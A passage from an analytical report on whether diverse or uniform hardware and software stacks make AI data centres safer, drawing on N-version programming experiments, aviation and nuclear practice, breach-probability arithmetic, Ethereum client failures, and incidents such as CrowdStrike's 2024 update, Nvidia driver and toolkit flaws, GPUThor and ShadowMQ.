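or 0.45 failures per million. That calculation gives every program the average failure rate, although the real rates ran from zero to more than 10,000 per million. Using each program's own rate lowers the prediction to about 0.3. By either calculation, real trios failed hundreds of times as often as independent ones would.

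Much of the improvement came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times and accounts for 218 of the average of 387 failures per program. The other 47 programs averaged 173 failures, so the trios' average of 131 is a modest gain over them. No trio failed more than 419 times, and almost every trio that failed at all came close to 419. The counts fit a population in which 18 of the 48 programs share one flaw. Any trio with at least two of those 18 would get the same 419 inputs wrong, because the flawed programs would hold the majority.

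It is less clear why the flaws are shared. The models learned from overlapping collections of code, and all read the same specification. Ron and colleagues traced some failures to a real ambiguity in it, although Knight and Leveson had thought their version was free of such problems. According to The Shape of Code, no known published study separates the effect of a common specification from the other causes.

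### A rocket, two aircraft makers and the nuclear regulators

A single fault can disable identical backups together. The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched on 4 June 1996, destroyed itself less than a minute into its flight. It carried two identical units to track its motion, both running the same software, so that one could take over from the other. The software came from the older Ariane 4, which picked up sideways speed more slowly. On the new rocket, a value related to that speed grew too large to store as a 16-bit number. The backup unit shut down, and the active unit did the same less than a tenth of a second later. The official inquiry found that the programme had prepared for random hardware failures but neglected software errors.

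Copies of the same software do not always fail together. Tandem, a maker of fault-tolerant computers, ran two copies of a program on separate, loosely synchronized machines. According to records that Littlewood and colleagues cite, the second copy survived 82 percent of the software failures that hit the first. Many bugs appear only when a machine is in some rare state, and the two machines were seldom in the same state at once. Ariane's units lacked this protection because both were measuring the motion of the same rocket.

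Airbus runs separately written programs on the flight computers of its A320, A330 and A340. Regulators did not rely on this when they certified the aircraft, but treated it as an extra reason for confidence. On the Boeing 777, each of the three main flight computers contains three processors of different makes, but all of them run software built from the same source code. Boeing decided against separate programs because the teams writing them would have had to restrict their contact with the engineers who set the requirements. That contact helps prevent misunderstandings of the requirements, which would otherwise end up in every version.

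Some systems only need to detect an error. On the older Airbus A310, two different programs control the wing flaps, and the system disconnects if their outputs differ by more than a set amount. Swedish State Railways used two programs for its signals around Gothenburg and turned the lights red whenever the programs' outputs differed. This works when stopping is safe and the two programs do not make the same mistake.

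Nuclear plants also have a safe way to stop. *Choosing Effective Methods for Design Diversity*, by Popov, Strigini and Romanovsky, describes the common arrangement, in which parallel channels of different design each read the plant's instruments and can each shut the reactor down alone. Regulators have dealt with common-cause failures since the US *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, which Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* calls the first guideline on modelling them. Under a 1994 Nuclear Regulatory Commission method, NUREG/CR-6303, analysts assume that identical blocks of a digital protection system fail together, then check whether the plant stays safe. The method distinguishes six kinds of diversity: design, equipment, function, people, signals and software.

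Littlewood and colleagues knew of no catastrophe attributed to a software design fault in a system with diverse programs. They also thought there was too little evidence to say how much the diversity had helped, because the individual programs were already very good.

Testing cannot easily show how much redundancy helps. To be 99 percent sure that a system fails less than once in 1,000 demands, its builders must watch it handle about 4,600 demands without a failure. For less than once in a million, they must watch about 4.6 million. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at the extreme reliability aircraft need, no experiment can justify assuming that copies fail independently.

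### Applying the lessons to AI fleets

Operators of AI fleets normally send each request to one machine, or one group of machines, and return its answer without voting among several. A second AI stack therefore does not, by itself, catch or correct wrong arithmetic on the first. Running every request on three makers' chips and taking the majority answer would roughly triple the cost. The vote would also have to allow for harmless disagreements, because correctly working chips can round numbers differently. Carnegie Mellon University (2024) lists this "consistent comparison problem" among the difficulties of running several versions of a program.

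A second stack can take over when the first one stops, so the pair of channels is a reasonable model here. Suppose a provider has two stacks with different chips and drivers but the same framework, and the framework causes a tenth of each stack's outages. β is then at least 10 percent. Adding a third stack with another maker's chips but the same framework would barely help. Boeing made a similar choice when it ran one program on three kinds of processor, which protects against a faulty processor but not against a fault in the program.

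The model also assumes that either channel can do the whole job, which is rarely true of AI fleets. When most of a provider's capacity comes from one maker, the smaller stack cannot take over the larger one's work, however independent the two are. To cover the loss, the provider would have to keep a lot of expensive hardware idle.

Large training runs gain even less, because they need all their machines at once. If a company splits a run across two stacks that each stop independently on one day in 1,000, the run stops on about two days in 1,000. Variety helps only if the company can finish the run on one stack when the other is down.

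Tandem's experience is encouraging for a uniform fleet. Thousands of identical AI servers handle different requests and are in different states, so a bug that needs a rare combination of events will usually crash them one at a time. The danger comes from triggers that reach all the servers at once, such as a bad update or a date the software cannot handle.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* measures how closely two systems' failures are linked by dividing the observed rate of joint failures by the rate expected if the systems failed independently. This ratio is 1 for independent systems and about 100 for the pair of channels with a β of 10 percent. The paper applies the ratio to AI models that write and check software, but a cloud provider with two kinds of accelerator could calculate it from its own outage logs.

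Such a figure would cover only accidents, because every probability in these models depends on inputs arriving by chance, and an attacker chooses the input. In the coding-agent experiment, the shared flaw affected about 0.04 percent of random inputs, but someone who knew about it could trigger it every time, on every program that had it. A backup also does not help against harms that need only one breach, such as the theft of a model's weights.

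## Does a second stack lower the risk or add another way in?

A second stack makes a model's weights easier to steal, because a thief needs to break into only one of the places where the owner keeps them. It also makes it harder to cut off every customer, because an attacker would have to disable every stack that could serve them.

### One breach or all of them

Suppose an AI company runs the same model on two stacks, and an attacker has a 5 percent chance of breaching each one in a given year. If the two outcomes are independent, the chance that the attacker breaches both is

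0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25 percent

The chance of breaching at least one is 1 minus the chance that both hold:

1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.0975, or 9.75 percent

With a single stack, the risk of a complete shutdown and the risk of theft would both be 5 percent. A second stack cuts the shutdown risk to a twentieth of that and nearly doubles the theft risk. A third would take them to about 0.01 percent and 14.3 percent.

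Suppose an attacker has a 5 percent chance of breaching each stack and needs to breach only one to commit the theft. Flaws common to both stacks move the chance of breaching at least one, and the chance of breaching both, closer to 5 percent. The chance of breaching at least one is 5 + 5 percent minus the chance of breaching both, so if the attacker breaches both 2 percent of the time, the chance of theft is 8 percent. Shared flaws therefore make the second stack a worse backup but make theft slightly less likely.

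Some harms fall in between. If the company ran every request on three independent stacks and returned the majority answer, an attacker would have to control at least two of them to falsify that answer. The chance of that is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7 percent.

The number of breaches an attacker needs also depends on the method of attack. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, give the example of the 13 root servers at the top of the internet's domain name system. A fire or flood would hit one site at a time, and an intruder who had to guess a separate password for each server would need 13 times the effort of breaking into one. A back door in software that all 13 run would remove nearly all of that extra effort. If corrupting one server could quietly corrupt the whole system, the 13 servers would give an attacker 13 ways in.

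Littlewood and Strigini also mention secret sharing, which splits a secret among several servers so that a thief must breach a minimum number of them. An AI company could encrypt its stored weights and keep half of the key on each stack. A thief would then have to breach both stacks, but losing either one would make the stored copy unreadable. This protects stored copies better than copies in use, because a chip normally needs the weights in readable form to run the model.

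Gorbenko, Romanovsky and colleagues (2019), in *From Analysing Operating System Vulnerabilities to Designing Multiversion Intrusion-Tolerant Architectures*, measured the trade-off in real software. For three Linux operating systems, they counted the flaws disclosed from 2012 to 2017 that an attacker could exploit over a network. They then considered a service that runs each system on its own server, behind a gateway that sends every request to all the servers and compares the answers. The service stays up if at least one server answers. With three servers, its answers stay correct if at least two are right, and its data stay secret only if no server is compromised.

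| Operating systems | Flaws that could stop the service | Flaws that could falsify answers | Flaws that could expose data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu | 496 | 335 | 336 |
| Red Hat | 354 | 267 | 275 |
| Novell | 145 | 91 | 99 |
| Novell and Red Hat | 46 | 91 | 329 |
| All three | 24 | 99 | 577 |

Compared with Novell alone, the three-system service has a sixth as many flaws that could stop it and almost six times as many that could expose its data. It does no better at preventing false answers. (With two servers, the gateway trusts Novell when the answers differ, so that row has the same 91 flaws as Novell alone.)

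These are counts of flaws, and many flaws never lead to a breach. They also leave out any flaws in the gateway, which every request passes through.

### A hundred organisations

Across a whole economy, a shared stack can make breaches happen together without changing their expected number. Suppose 100 organisations each have a 5 percent chance of a breach this year. If they all run the same stack, and an attacker who breaches it reaches all of them, there is a 5 percent chance that all 100 are breached. If each has its own stack, the breaches are independent. The expected number of victims is five in both cases.

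Let X be the number of victims, n the number of organisations and p the chance of a breach. On the shared stack, X equals n with probability p and is otherwise zero. The average of X is np and the average of X² is n²p, so

Var(X) = n²p − (np)² = n²p(1 − p)

On separate stacks, each organisation adds 1 to X with probability p and otherwise adds 0. The variance of each contribution is p − p², or p(1 − p). Variances of independent quantities add up, so

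Var(X) = np(1 − p)

With n organisations, the variance in how many fall is n times as large on a shared stack as on separate stacks. In this example of 100 organisations, it is 475 rather than 4.75. The chance that all 100 fall together is one in 20 on the shared stack and 0.05^100, or about 8 × 10^-131, on separate stacks.

Variance affects expected harm when harm grows faster than the number of victims. If each breach did the same damage however many others there were, the variance would not change the expected total. Suppose harm grows with the square of the number of victims, X. The average of X² is the variance plus the square of the mean, which is 475 + 25 = 500 for the shared stack and 4.75 + 25 = 29.75 for the separate ones. The shared stack's expected harm is about 17 times as high, even though the expected number of victims is the same.

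This could apply to hospitals. Suppose a region could cope with 20 of its 100 hospitals closing. Closures would exceed that limit one year in 20 if the hospitals shared a stack, and about one year in 50 million if each had its own.

Insurers already worry about harm of this kind. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could erase several trillion dollars of economic output if it started a slowdown and insurers then withdrew cover. Variance is also costly for insurers. If each of the 100 organisations had a $10 million policy and claimed all of it after a breach, claims would average $50 million a year in either world. With the shared stack, though, the insurer would need $1 billion available for a year when all 100 were breached. For now, insurers limit this exposure by capping payouts at low amounts and excluding large outages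 at AI model suppliers.

Harm can also grow more slowly than the number of victims. Suppose the 100 organisations all hold copies of one dangerous model, and one theft is enough for the thief to publish it. On separate stacks, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4 percent. On the shared stack it is 5 percent. Someone who mainly fears the release of a dangerous model could reasonably prefer the monoculture if its stack were no easier to breach than each separate one.

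Real markets lie between these two worlds. If stack 1 serves a fraction s₁ of the organisations, stack 2 a fraction s₂, and so on, and the stacks fail independently, then

Var(X) = n²p(1 − p) × (s₁² + s₂² + …)

The sum in brackets is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which was between 0.46 and 0.48 for chip designers at the end of 2025. If no flaw affects more than one maker's chips, that mix of chips had a little under half the variance of a complete monoculture.

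### Are all stacks equally easy to breach?

The comparison so far gives every stack the same 5 percent. A stack's popularity probably changes that figure, and could raise or lower it. An attacker who spends months finding a flaw can reuse it on every machine that has it, which makes a dominant stack the most rewarding target. But its supplier can spread the cost of a large security team over many customers, and more outside researchers look for its flaws.

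Suppose small suppliers are worse at security, so that each separate stack has a 20 percent chance of being breached in a given year and the shared one has a 5 percent chance. The separate stacks then produce an average of 20 victims a year, and the shared stack produces five. If harm grows with the square of the number of victims, the average harm is 416 for the separate stacks and 500 for the shared one. The shared stack therefore has a quarter as many victims on average but causes about 20 percent more harm by this measure. If the separate stacks were as safe as in the first example, the shared stack's chance of being breached would have to be below 0.3 percent to match them.

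A dominant supplier's security can change greatly over time. Securosis' *Ranum's Right, for the Wrong Reasons* (2010) observed that much of the case against Windows had rested on Microsoft's "culture of insecurity", but Microsoft had since begun to take security seriously.

Rare software tends to attract fewer attackers, but AI may now be weakening that protection. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model announced in April 2026, could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser without human help. When finding flaws takes little effort, it can be worthwhile for an attacker to search even a stack with few users. Its maintainers can run the same search, but a small team may struggle to fix all the flaws it finds. Public figures on how often attackers breach each kind of AI stack do not seem to exist, so nobody can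 say whether attackers or maintainers benefit more.

### Schneier's second thoughts

By 2010 Schneier still thought monoculture dangerous, but found three faults in the argument he had signed in 2003.

His first objection was the same as Aucsmith's, that computers with the same software still differ from one another. The Storm worm infected between one and ten million of more than a billion possible victims, because the others had updated antivirus programs, locked-down networks or some other difference. The assumption that one breach reaches all 100 organisations is therefore a worst case. A disease can also destroy only part of a crop monoculture. Rosenzweig (2021) notes in *The Cyber Monoculture Risk* that more than 70 percent of American farmers grew the same variety of corn in 1970, when a blight destroyed a little over 15 percent of North America's corn.

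This objection is weaker for AI. The differences that limited Storm came from millions of people and firms setting up their own machines. Five companies own most of the world's AI computing capacity, and each can give thousands of servers the same configuration.

Schneier also came to agree with Aucsmith about a drawback of diversity. He considered one system locked down by experts far more secure than two run by less expert staff. ADTmag's *Questioning the Monoculture Argument* (2004) had made the same point, questioning whether any firm's staff could secure eight web servers and five databases better than one of each.

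As with Aucsmith's airline, this justifies uniformity within one organisation but not across all organisations. If 100 companies each pick one of several stacks, none needs two sets of experts, and they are much less likely to all fail at once. But no company has much reason to choose the rarer stack for everyone else's benefit.

Rosenzweig, a former US homeland security official, accepts that uniformity is worth its risks for most organisations. He makes an exception for government systems that support national defence, and wants agencies to buy office software from more than one provider. According to a market study he cites, Microsoft had about 85 percent of the US government's office productivity market. (He disclosed that his consulting firm had clients with an interest in the subject.)

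His proposal would help an agency keep working during a failure but do less to stop spies. If an agency split its email between two providers, each breach would expose half as much, but there would be two systems to breach. An AI company cannot divide a model this way, because each stack needs a complete copy to run it.

The third fault, which Charney had raised in 2004, was that two operating systems add very little variety. South American farmers, by contrast, grow hundreds of kinds of potato, and Schneier concluded that "two is little better than one". Under the formulas above, a second stack helps more than that. Two equal, independent stacks halve the variance and cut the chance of losing everything from one in 20 to one in 400. Schneier's judgement fits better when an attacker is willing to prepare an attack on each stack, or when the stacks share many flaws.

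He added that a network is roughly as secure as its weakest part, so a mixed network is open to attacks on any of its components. This is true of theft and of any intrusion that can spread between components, but not of a shutdown that requires every component to fail.

He advised spending more effort on protecting existing infrastructure. He compared lobsters, which lay thousands of eggs and ignore them, with birds, which lay a few and guard them, and he thought computing was more like the birds. AI data centres fit the bird comparison even better than the office networks of 2010 did, since there are few of them and each is very expensive.

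### How many flaws do operating systems share?

The value of a second stack depends on how often one flaw affects both. Garcia, Bessani and colleagues (2013) studied this for operating systems in *Analysis of operating system diversity for intrusion tolerance*. They sorted 2,270 flaws in 11 systems by hand, using reports from 1994 to 2011 in the US government's National Vulnerability Database.

Operating systems shared far more flaws with others in their family than with systems from other families. Windows 2000 and Windows Server 2003 shared 265 of the 790 flaws found in either, while Windows Server 2003 and OpenBSD, a free system descended from Unix, shared two of 711.

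Few flaws affected more than two systems. Excluding flaws in applications and those that attackers could not exploit remotely, seven affected four or more. Three of the seven involved TCP, the protocol that computers use to exchange data reliably, and one of these affected six systems. Schneier had warned that computers must share protocols to communicate, so some monoculture is unavoidable. The TCP flaws let attackers interrupt a service but not read or change its data.

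Garcia and colleagues also tested whether buyers could use past overlap in flaws to choose systems. Using only reports from 2000 to 2009, they chose the four established systems that had shared the fewest flaws. Over the next two years, those four had two flaws in common. When the researchers repeated the test for servers stripped of applications and open only to network attacks, the chosen set shared none.

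The data could make diversity look better than it is. Flaws in software with few users may go unreported because researchers pay less attention to it. The database also does not record whether whoever reported a flaw in one system checked the others for it. Gorbenko and colleagues add that the database lists the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, as a separate product, so the earlier study may have missed flaws in it. When they included the kernel, they found 330 flaws common to Ubuntu and Novell, of which 301 were in the kernel. They still found no flaws that Windows shared with any of the other five systems they examined.

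Servers with rival AI chips usually run some version of Linux, and often the same framework, so they may resemble Ubuntu and Novell more than Windows and OpenBSD. A similar count of flaws in accelerators, drivers and frameworks would show how much the rival stacks overlap.

### Ethereum's independent programs

Ethereum is a real-world test of software diversity. It is a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep in agreement. Several teams have written programs, called clients, that do this to the same specification, and each computer's operator chooses one. Operators vote on new blocks of transactions, and a block becomes final when those with two-thirds of the voting weight support it.

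On 4 December 2025 nearly all the machines running one client, Prysm, ran short of computing resources. *Mainnet postmortems*, by Prysm's developer Offchain Labs, traces the failure to votes that seem to have come from machines out of step with the network. To check these votes, Prysm rebuilt an earlier state of the ledger, and some machines tried to do this more than 700 times at once. The faulty code had already run on test networks for a month without meeting the conditions that triggered the failure.

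Participation in the voting fell to 75 percent. Over about four and a half hours the network missed 248 of 1,344 blocks, and operators lost about 382 ether, Ethereum's currency, in rewards. The ledger kept finalising blocks throughout. Operators could fix the problem by restarting with a different setting. The developers announced this fix about an hour after receiving the first reports. *Post Fusaka issues summary*, a preliminary report on that month's problems, notes that blocks took a very long time to arrive during the incident.

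Prysm's developers credit the other clients for the small effect on users. They write that a faulty client with more than a third of the network would have delayed finality, and one with more than two-thirds could have finalised an invalid ledger. The incident may also have made the next one more dangerous. The developers estimated afterwards that a competing client, Lighthouse, might have more than 56 percent of the network, and they attributed this to the failure.

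Independent clients have also failed together. In May 2023 a burst of outdated votes overloaded both Prysm and another client, Teku. Prysm had only about a third of the network, but participation fell as low as 30.7 percent. Finality stopped for about 25 minutes one day and about an hour the next. As in Knight and Leveson's experiment, programs written by separate teams failed on the same input.

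Lighthouse survived because it discarded the troublesome votes. Prysm's developers had designed their client to process them so that it could choose the correct ledger if the network ever split into rival versions. Offchain Labs concedes that Lighthouse's approach was better that day, but says it would have caused trouble in a split. The teams' different trade-offs protected the network more than the mere existence of two programs did.

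Other clients can also catch wrong results. According to Flashbots' *BuilderNet Incident Report* (2025), a service that assembles blocks for Ethereum began producing invalid ones on 9 December 2025, after a planned rule change, because a component it relied on lacked an update. The rest of the network rejected the blocks, and the service recovered within an hour.

Ethereum is unusually well placed to benefit from diversity. Its clients all check the same blocks, so the network can keep running when a quarter of its validators go offline. AI providers rarely have enough spare machines to withstand a similar loss. Ethereum's ledger is also public, so adding a client does not create another copy of a secret, whereas a company that keeps its model on two kinds of chip gives thieves a second copy to steal.

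## What has happened when shared parts of the AI stack were flawed?

Companies that run AI data centres, unlike Ethereum's developers, rarely publish detailed accounts of their failures. The best measurements of how far one supplier's mistake can spread therefore come from outside AI, from a faulty update that the security company CrowdStrike sent out in July 2024.

### CrowdStrike's 78 minutes

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that watches business computers for signs of an attack. Part of Falcon runs inside the operating system with full privileges, as part of Nvidia's driver does, so a mistake there can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike also sends Falcon small files describing new attack methods, often several times a day. In 2024, customers could delay new versions of Falcon but not these files.

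On 19 July one file made Falcon look for a 21st piece of input when it had only 20. Windows computers that received the file crashed, and most crashed again on restarting. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had already disabled about 8.5 million machines. Most could not run long enough to download a fix, so staff had to repair many by hand. Six days later, CrowdStrike's chief executive said that more than 97 percent of Falcon's Windows installations were running again.

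The 8.5 million machines were less than 1 percent of the world's Windows computers, but they included the systems of airlines, banks and hospitals. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and estimated its costs at $500 million. Parametrix, which insures against cloud outages, estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion among the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, and expected insurance to cover only 10 to 20 percent of that. A supplier with a small share of all machines can still cause widespread harm if many others depend on its customers.

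The Slammer worm infected computers whose owners had not installed a patch, whereas CrowdStrike's faulty file crashed computers that received an update promptly. Computers that were switched off during the 78 minutes the file was available were unaffected, as were Linux and Apple computers running Falcon, because the file was only for Windows.

### Nvidia's Container Toolkit

Cloud providers often run several customers' programs on one server. Each program runs in a container, a package that includes the files it needs and is isolated from other containers. Nvidia's Container Toolkit connects containers to the server's GPUs. The cloud-security company Wiz, in its report *NVIDIAScape*, calls the toolkit the backbone of many AI services at all the major cloud providers.

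Wiz's researchers found that a malicious container could use a flaw in the toolkit to break out and take full control of the server. An attacker could then read, alter or steal the data and models of every other customer on that machine. The flaw, CVE-2025-23266, scored 9.0 out of 10 for severity. Wiz estimated that about 37 percent of cloud environments were vulnerable (Çıtak, 2025).

The estimate is a better guide to how widespread the toolkit is than to how many organisations were in serious danger, because a provider that runs other people's containers on shared servers is far more exposed than a company that runs only its own.

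Wiz reported the flaw to Nvidia at a hacking contest in Berlin on 17 May 2025. Nvidia published its security bulletin 59 days later, on 15 July. Operators who couldn't upgrade immediately could switch off the faulty feature. On 18 July the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, according to the official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025). This assessment came three days after the bulletin, so it is weak evidence about what attackers did later.

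CISA also judged that attackers could not readily automate the attack, an important difference from the worms that worried Geer and colleagues. An intruder must get a container running on each target, for example by renting space there or tricking a developer. But one intruder could rent space at several cloud providers.

Wiz had found a similar flaw in the same toolkit a year earlier, and it also allowed a complete takeover. The two discoveries might mean that the toolkit is badly made, or that its popularity attracts researchers who find its flaws before criminals do.

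### The breach at NHN Cloud

On 6 December 2026, NHN Cloud, one of South Korea's largest cloud providers, disclosed that attackers had entered its data centre in Gwangju through flaws in Nvidia's GPU drivers. ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud's Hypervisor* (2026) summarises the company's notice, drawing on a report by the security news site BleepingComputer. The attackers broke into containers and reached a hypervisor, the software that keeps one customer's virtual machines separate from another's. They installed malware, and some customers' machines on that hypervisor had been communicating with outside addresses.

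The breached site, South Korea's National AI Data Center, runs AI work for around 200 institutions and commercial clients (Faisal, 2026, *Hackers Breach South Korea's National AI Data Center*). NHN Cloud has more than 7,200 customers in all, including the Bank of Korea, but has not said that the attackers reached most of them.

The harm is still unclear. According to the headline of Fadilpašić's *Hackers used Nvidia GPU driver exploit in NHN Cloud malware hit* (2026), the company said that no data was stolen, but NHN Cloud said only that it had not confirmed a leak of personal data. National Business Daily's *英伟达，直线跳水！其GPU被曝重大安全漏洞* (2026) reports that the company is warning affected customers individually about a possible leak. NHN Cloud blocked the attackers' addresses, isolated the machines they had used and revoked access rights that it believed they had obtained.

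NHN Cloud logged the first intrusion attempt on 29 November but has not named the flaws the attackers used. Nvidia had published five serious driver flaws on 30 September. If the attackers used one of those, NHN Cloud had not installed an available fix everywhere. If they used a flaw Nvidia did not know about, every operator running the same driver was exposed and none could have patched it. NHN Cloud blamed Nvidia's driver in its own early account, and the investigation continues.

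TMTPost's *英伟达GPU被曝存在漏洞*, citing the Chinese broadcaster CCTV, reports that NHN Cloud buys most of its AI chips from Nvidia and the rest from Intel and from British and Korean companies. Having several suppliers did not keep the intruders out, though it could have helped if NHN Cloud had been forced to shut down its Nvidia servers.

Different versions of a driver can have the same flaw, which weakens Aucsmith's objection to market share. eSecurity Planet's *Nvidia GPU Driver Flaws Enable Privilege Escalation Across Platforms* describes a flaw that affected at least four branches of Nvidia's Linux driver, so an operator on an older branch was no safer. Another flaw, in the software that divides a GPU among virtual machines, might have let one customer's machine take over the hypervisor, crossing the same boundary that NHN Cloud's attackers did.

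### GPUThor

A patch can fix a driver flaw, but a flaw in memory chips stays until someone replaces the hardware. Memory chips store each bit as a small electrical charge, and repeatedly reading one row of cells can drain charge from neighbouring rows until some of their bits flip. An attacker can use this effect, called Rowhammer, to change someone else's data. Researchers discovered it in ordinary computer memory more than a decade ago, and in 2025 a University of Toronto team produced it on an Nvidia workstation card.

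Nvidia recommended turning on error correction, which stores extra bits so the card can repair a single flipped bit in each small block of data. The team's first attack flipped only about 16 bits per gigabyte, so two flips almost never landed in the same block.

In August 2026 the team released a much stronger attack in *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026). With error correction off, it flipped between 72,000 and 377,000 bits per gigabyte on four workstation cards from Nvidia's Ampere generation. At that density, some blocks of memory contain two or three flipped bits. Error correction can detect two flipped bits in a block but not repair them, and it can miss three.

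The researchers then turned error correction on for one model, the RTX A6000. The attack still caused an average of about one uncorrectable error an hour, and each error put the card out of use until someone reset it. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) gives a lower rate of 11 errors during a day spent attacking one section of memory. Either rate would keep interrupting a customer's work. The researchers also used the attack to take full control of the host computer.

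Nvidia had given all its customers the same advice, so owners of that card who followed it lost their protection at the same time. Lin and colleagues told Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon about the flaw on 29 April, and Nvidia asked them to wait until 25 August, 118 days later, when it planned to publish a notice. The researchers recommend not sharing a card between customers, restricting untrusted programs and watching the counters that record memory errors.

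The largest AI data centres may not be at risk from this attack. All four cards use GDDR6 memory, whereas Nvidia's H100 and its other main data-centre accelerators use high-bandwidth memory, which the four tests did not cover. An attacker must also be able to run a program on the card. Rowhammer can also affect rival chips, since they can use the same memory, but an attacker would have to adapt GPUThor for them because it relies on details of how Nvidia's chips handle memory requests.

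### Copied code in serving software

A monoculture can also form where no supplier dominates. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Oligo Security, a software-security company, had found nearly the same weakness, a pattern it calls ShadowMQ, in model-serving programs from Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and Modular, and in the open-source projects vLLM and SGLang. The programs accepted messages from the network without checking who had sent them, then unpacked them with a Python tool that can run code hidden in a message. Anyone able to reach such a server could take it over and steal the model.

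Oligo blames programmers who copied code from one project to another. Its clearest example is a file in SGLang that is marked at the top as adapted from vLLM. Oligo also says that Modular borrowed from both projects. The evidence that Meta and Nvidia took part in the copying is weaker. Because the function was convenient and its documentation rarely warned of the danger, their programmers may have made the same mistake separately, as Knight and Leveson's students did.

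| Serving program | Fix, as of Oligo's report |
|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Stack | October 2024 |
| vLLM | May 2025 |
| Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM | May 2025 |
| Modular's Max Server | June 2025 |
| SGLang | incomplete |
| Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve, a research program | none |

Projects that copied the flawed code did not receive the fix when the original was repaired. vLLM fixed the flaw seven months after Meta did, and SGLang, which had copied vLLM's code, still lacked a complete fix. These delays show how long the weakness stayed in use after one team had fixed it, not how quickly each team acted once Oligo warned it.

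SGLang's adopters include Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Google Cloud and Amazon's cloud business, so customers who choose different chips may still run the same vulnerable program. Oligo found thousands of connections of the affected kind exposed to the internet, some clearly on working AI servers. It showed that an attacker could take over two of the vulnerable programs but did not report that criminals had used the flaw.

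### Has one breach hit several providers at once?

No public report seems to describe a single flaw that let attackers into several large AI cloud providers at once. The NHN Cloud breach involved one provider, and researchers found the other flaws before any known attacker used them.

The closest case is the campaign that Oligo calls ShadowRay. Attackers broke into servers running Ray, an open-source program that spreads AI work across many machines, and used some of them to mine cryptocurrency. They reached many organisations through this one program, but the campaign took months and mostly hit servers that their owners had left open to the internet. Insurers worry about correlated losses of this sort, though these were far smaller and slower than the losses CrowdStrike caused.

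The absence of a breach of several major providers is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. If such a breach had a 5 percent chance of happening each year, the chance of seeing none in the four years since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 would be 0.95⁴, or 81 percent. Even if the yearly chance were 20 percent, it would be 41 percent. The record is therefore strong evidence only against the belief that such breaches happen nearly every year.

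The public would also hear about a breach that causes an outage much sooner than one in which a thief copies a model. Outages are obvious within minutes, while the thief has good reason to stay quiet and may prefer not to enter several providers at once. Operators rarely explain how intruders got in, so two breaches through the same driver might look unrelated.

### One patch for everyone

Supporters of a uniform stack can point to how these flaws were repaired. One Nvidia release fixed the Container Toolkit for all its users, while six teams had to repair ShadowMQ separately and two had not finished. An operator with thousands of identical servers also needs to test a patch only once, while one with two stacks has to keep up with urgent fixes for both.

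A patch protects only the machines on which operators have installed it. Until then, publishing it can help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. Google reported in November 2026 that hackers were using AI agents to do this (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, Associated Press). In a monoculture, one patch can therefore protect the most machines, but publishing it can also put the most unpatched machines at risk.

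AI has greatly increased the number of patches. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). A researcher at the security firm VulnCheck counted 100,000 flaws disclosed across all software that year, of which attackers were known to have exploited 1,363, or about one in 73. An operator who rushes to install every patch risks breaking something each time, mostly to fix flaws that no known attacker has used. But some of those flaws will attract attackers later, and the operator can't be sure in advance which ones.

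Specialists disagree about whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks it helps defenders more and says it lets companies find ten times as many flaws. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, thinks AI is better at exploiting flaws than at fixing them. Both could be right, because defenders who find a flaw must still write a patch, test it and install it on machines in use, while an attacker needs only one unpatched machine.

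In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency (NSA) within about a week. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the NSA's systems had failed to restart properly after urgent patches to PHP, a programming language used by many websites, in which AI had helped to find serious flaws. The government and the companies found no evidence that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them.

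The agency's outage is the only one that an official tied directly to hurried patching. Microsoft traced part of its own outage to a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing months earlier, in the summer. None of the reported causes involved AI chips, so these outages are evidence about patching in general, not Nvidia's software in particular. Yuval Itzchakov, the technology chief of a security company, told Reuters that emergency patches now go into core systems within hours, often without full testing, and that they change components that everything else depends on. Nvidia's driver is such a component on an AI server.

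Each data centre decides when to install a new Nvidia driver, a protection that CrowdStrike's customers lacked. If they install it at different times, a bad release will do damage in only a few places before the rest hear about it. An urgent security flaw removes much of that protection. If attackers can work out how to exploit the flaw within days of its patch, operators everywhere have reason to install the same release that week, even if they would rather test it on a few machines first. A defect in that release could then stop AI systems at many providers at once, without any attack.

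## Does a uniform stack make it easier to check what an AI system did?

Operators learn of a crash within minutes, but they take much longer to notice that some servers are giving slightly worse answers, and longer still to find out which chip, program or setting is responsible. People who favour a uniform stack expect this work to go faster when the machines are alike. They also expect uniformity to help outsiders, such as auditors or treaty inspectors, confirm what a company's chips have been doing.

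### Three faults in Claude

Anthropic runs its Claude models on Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon Trainium chips. In August and early September 2025, three separate faults made some of Claude's answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains them in unusual detail.

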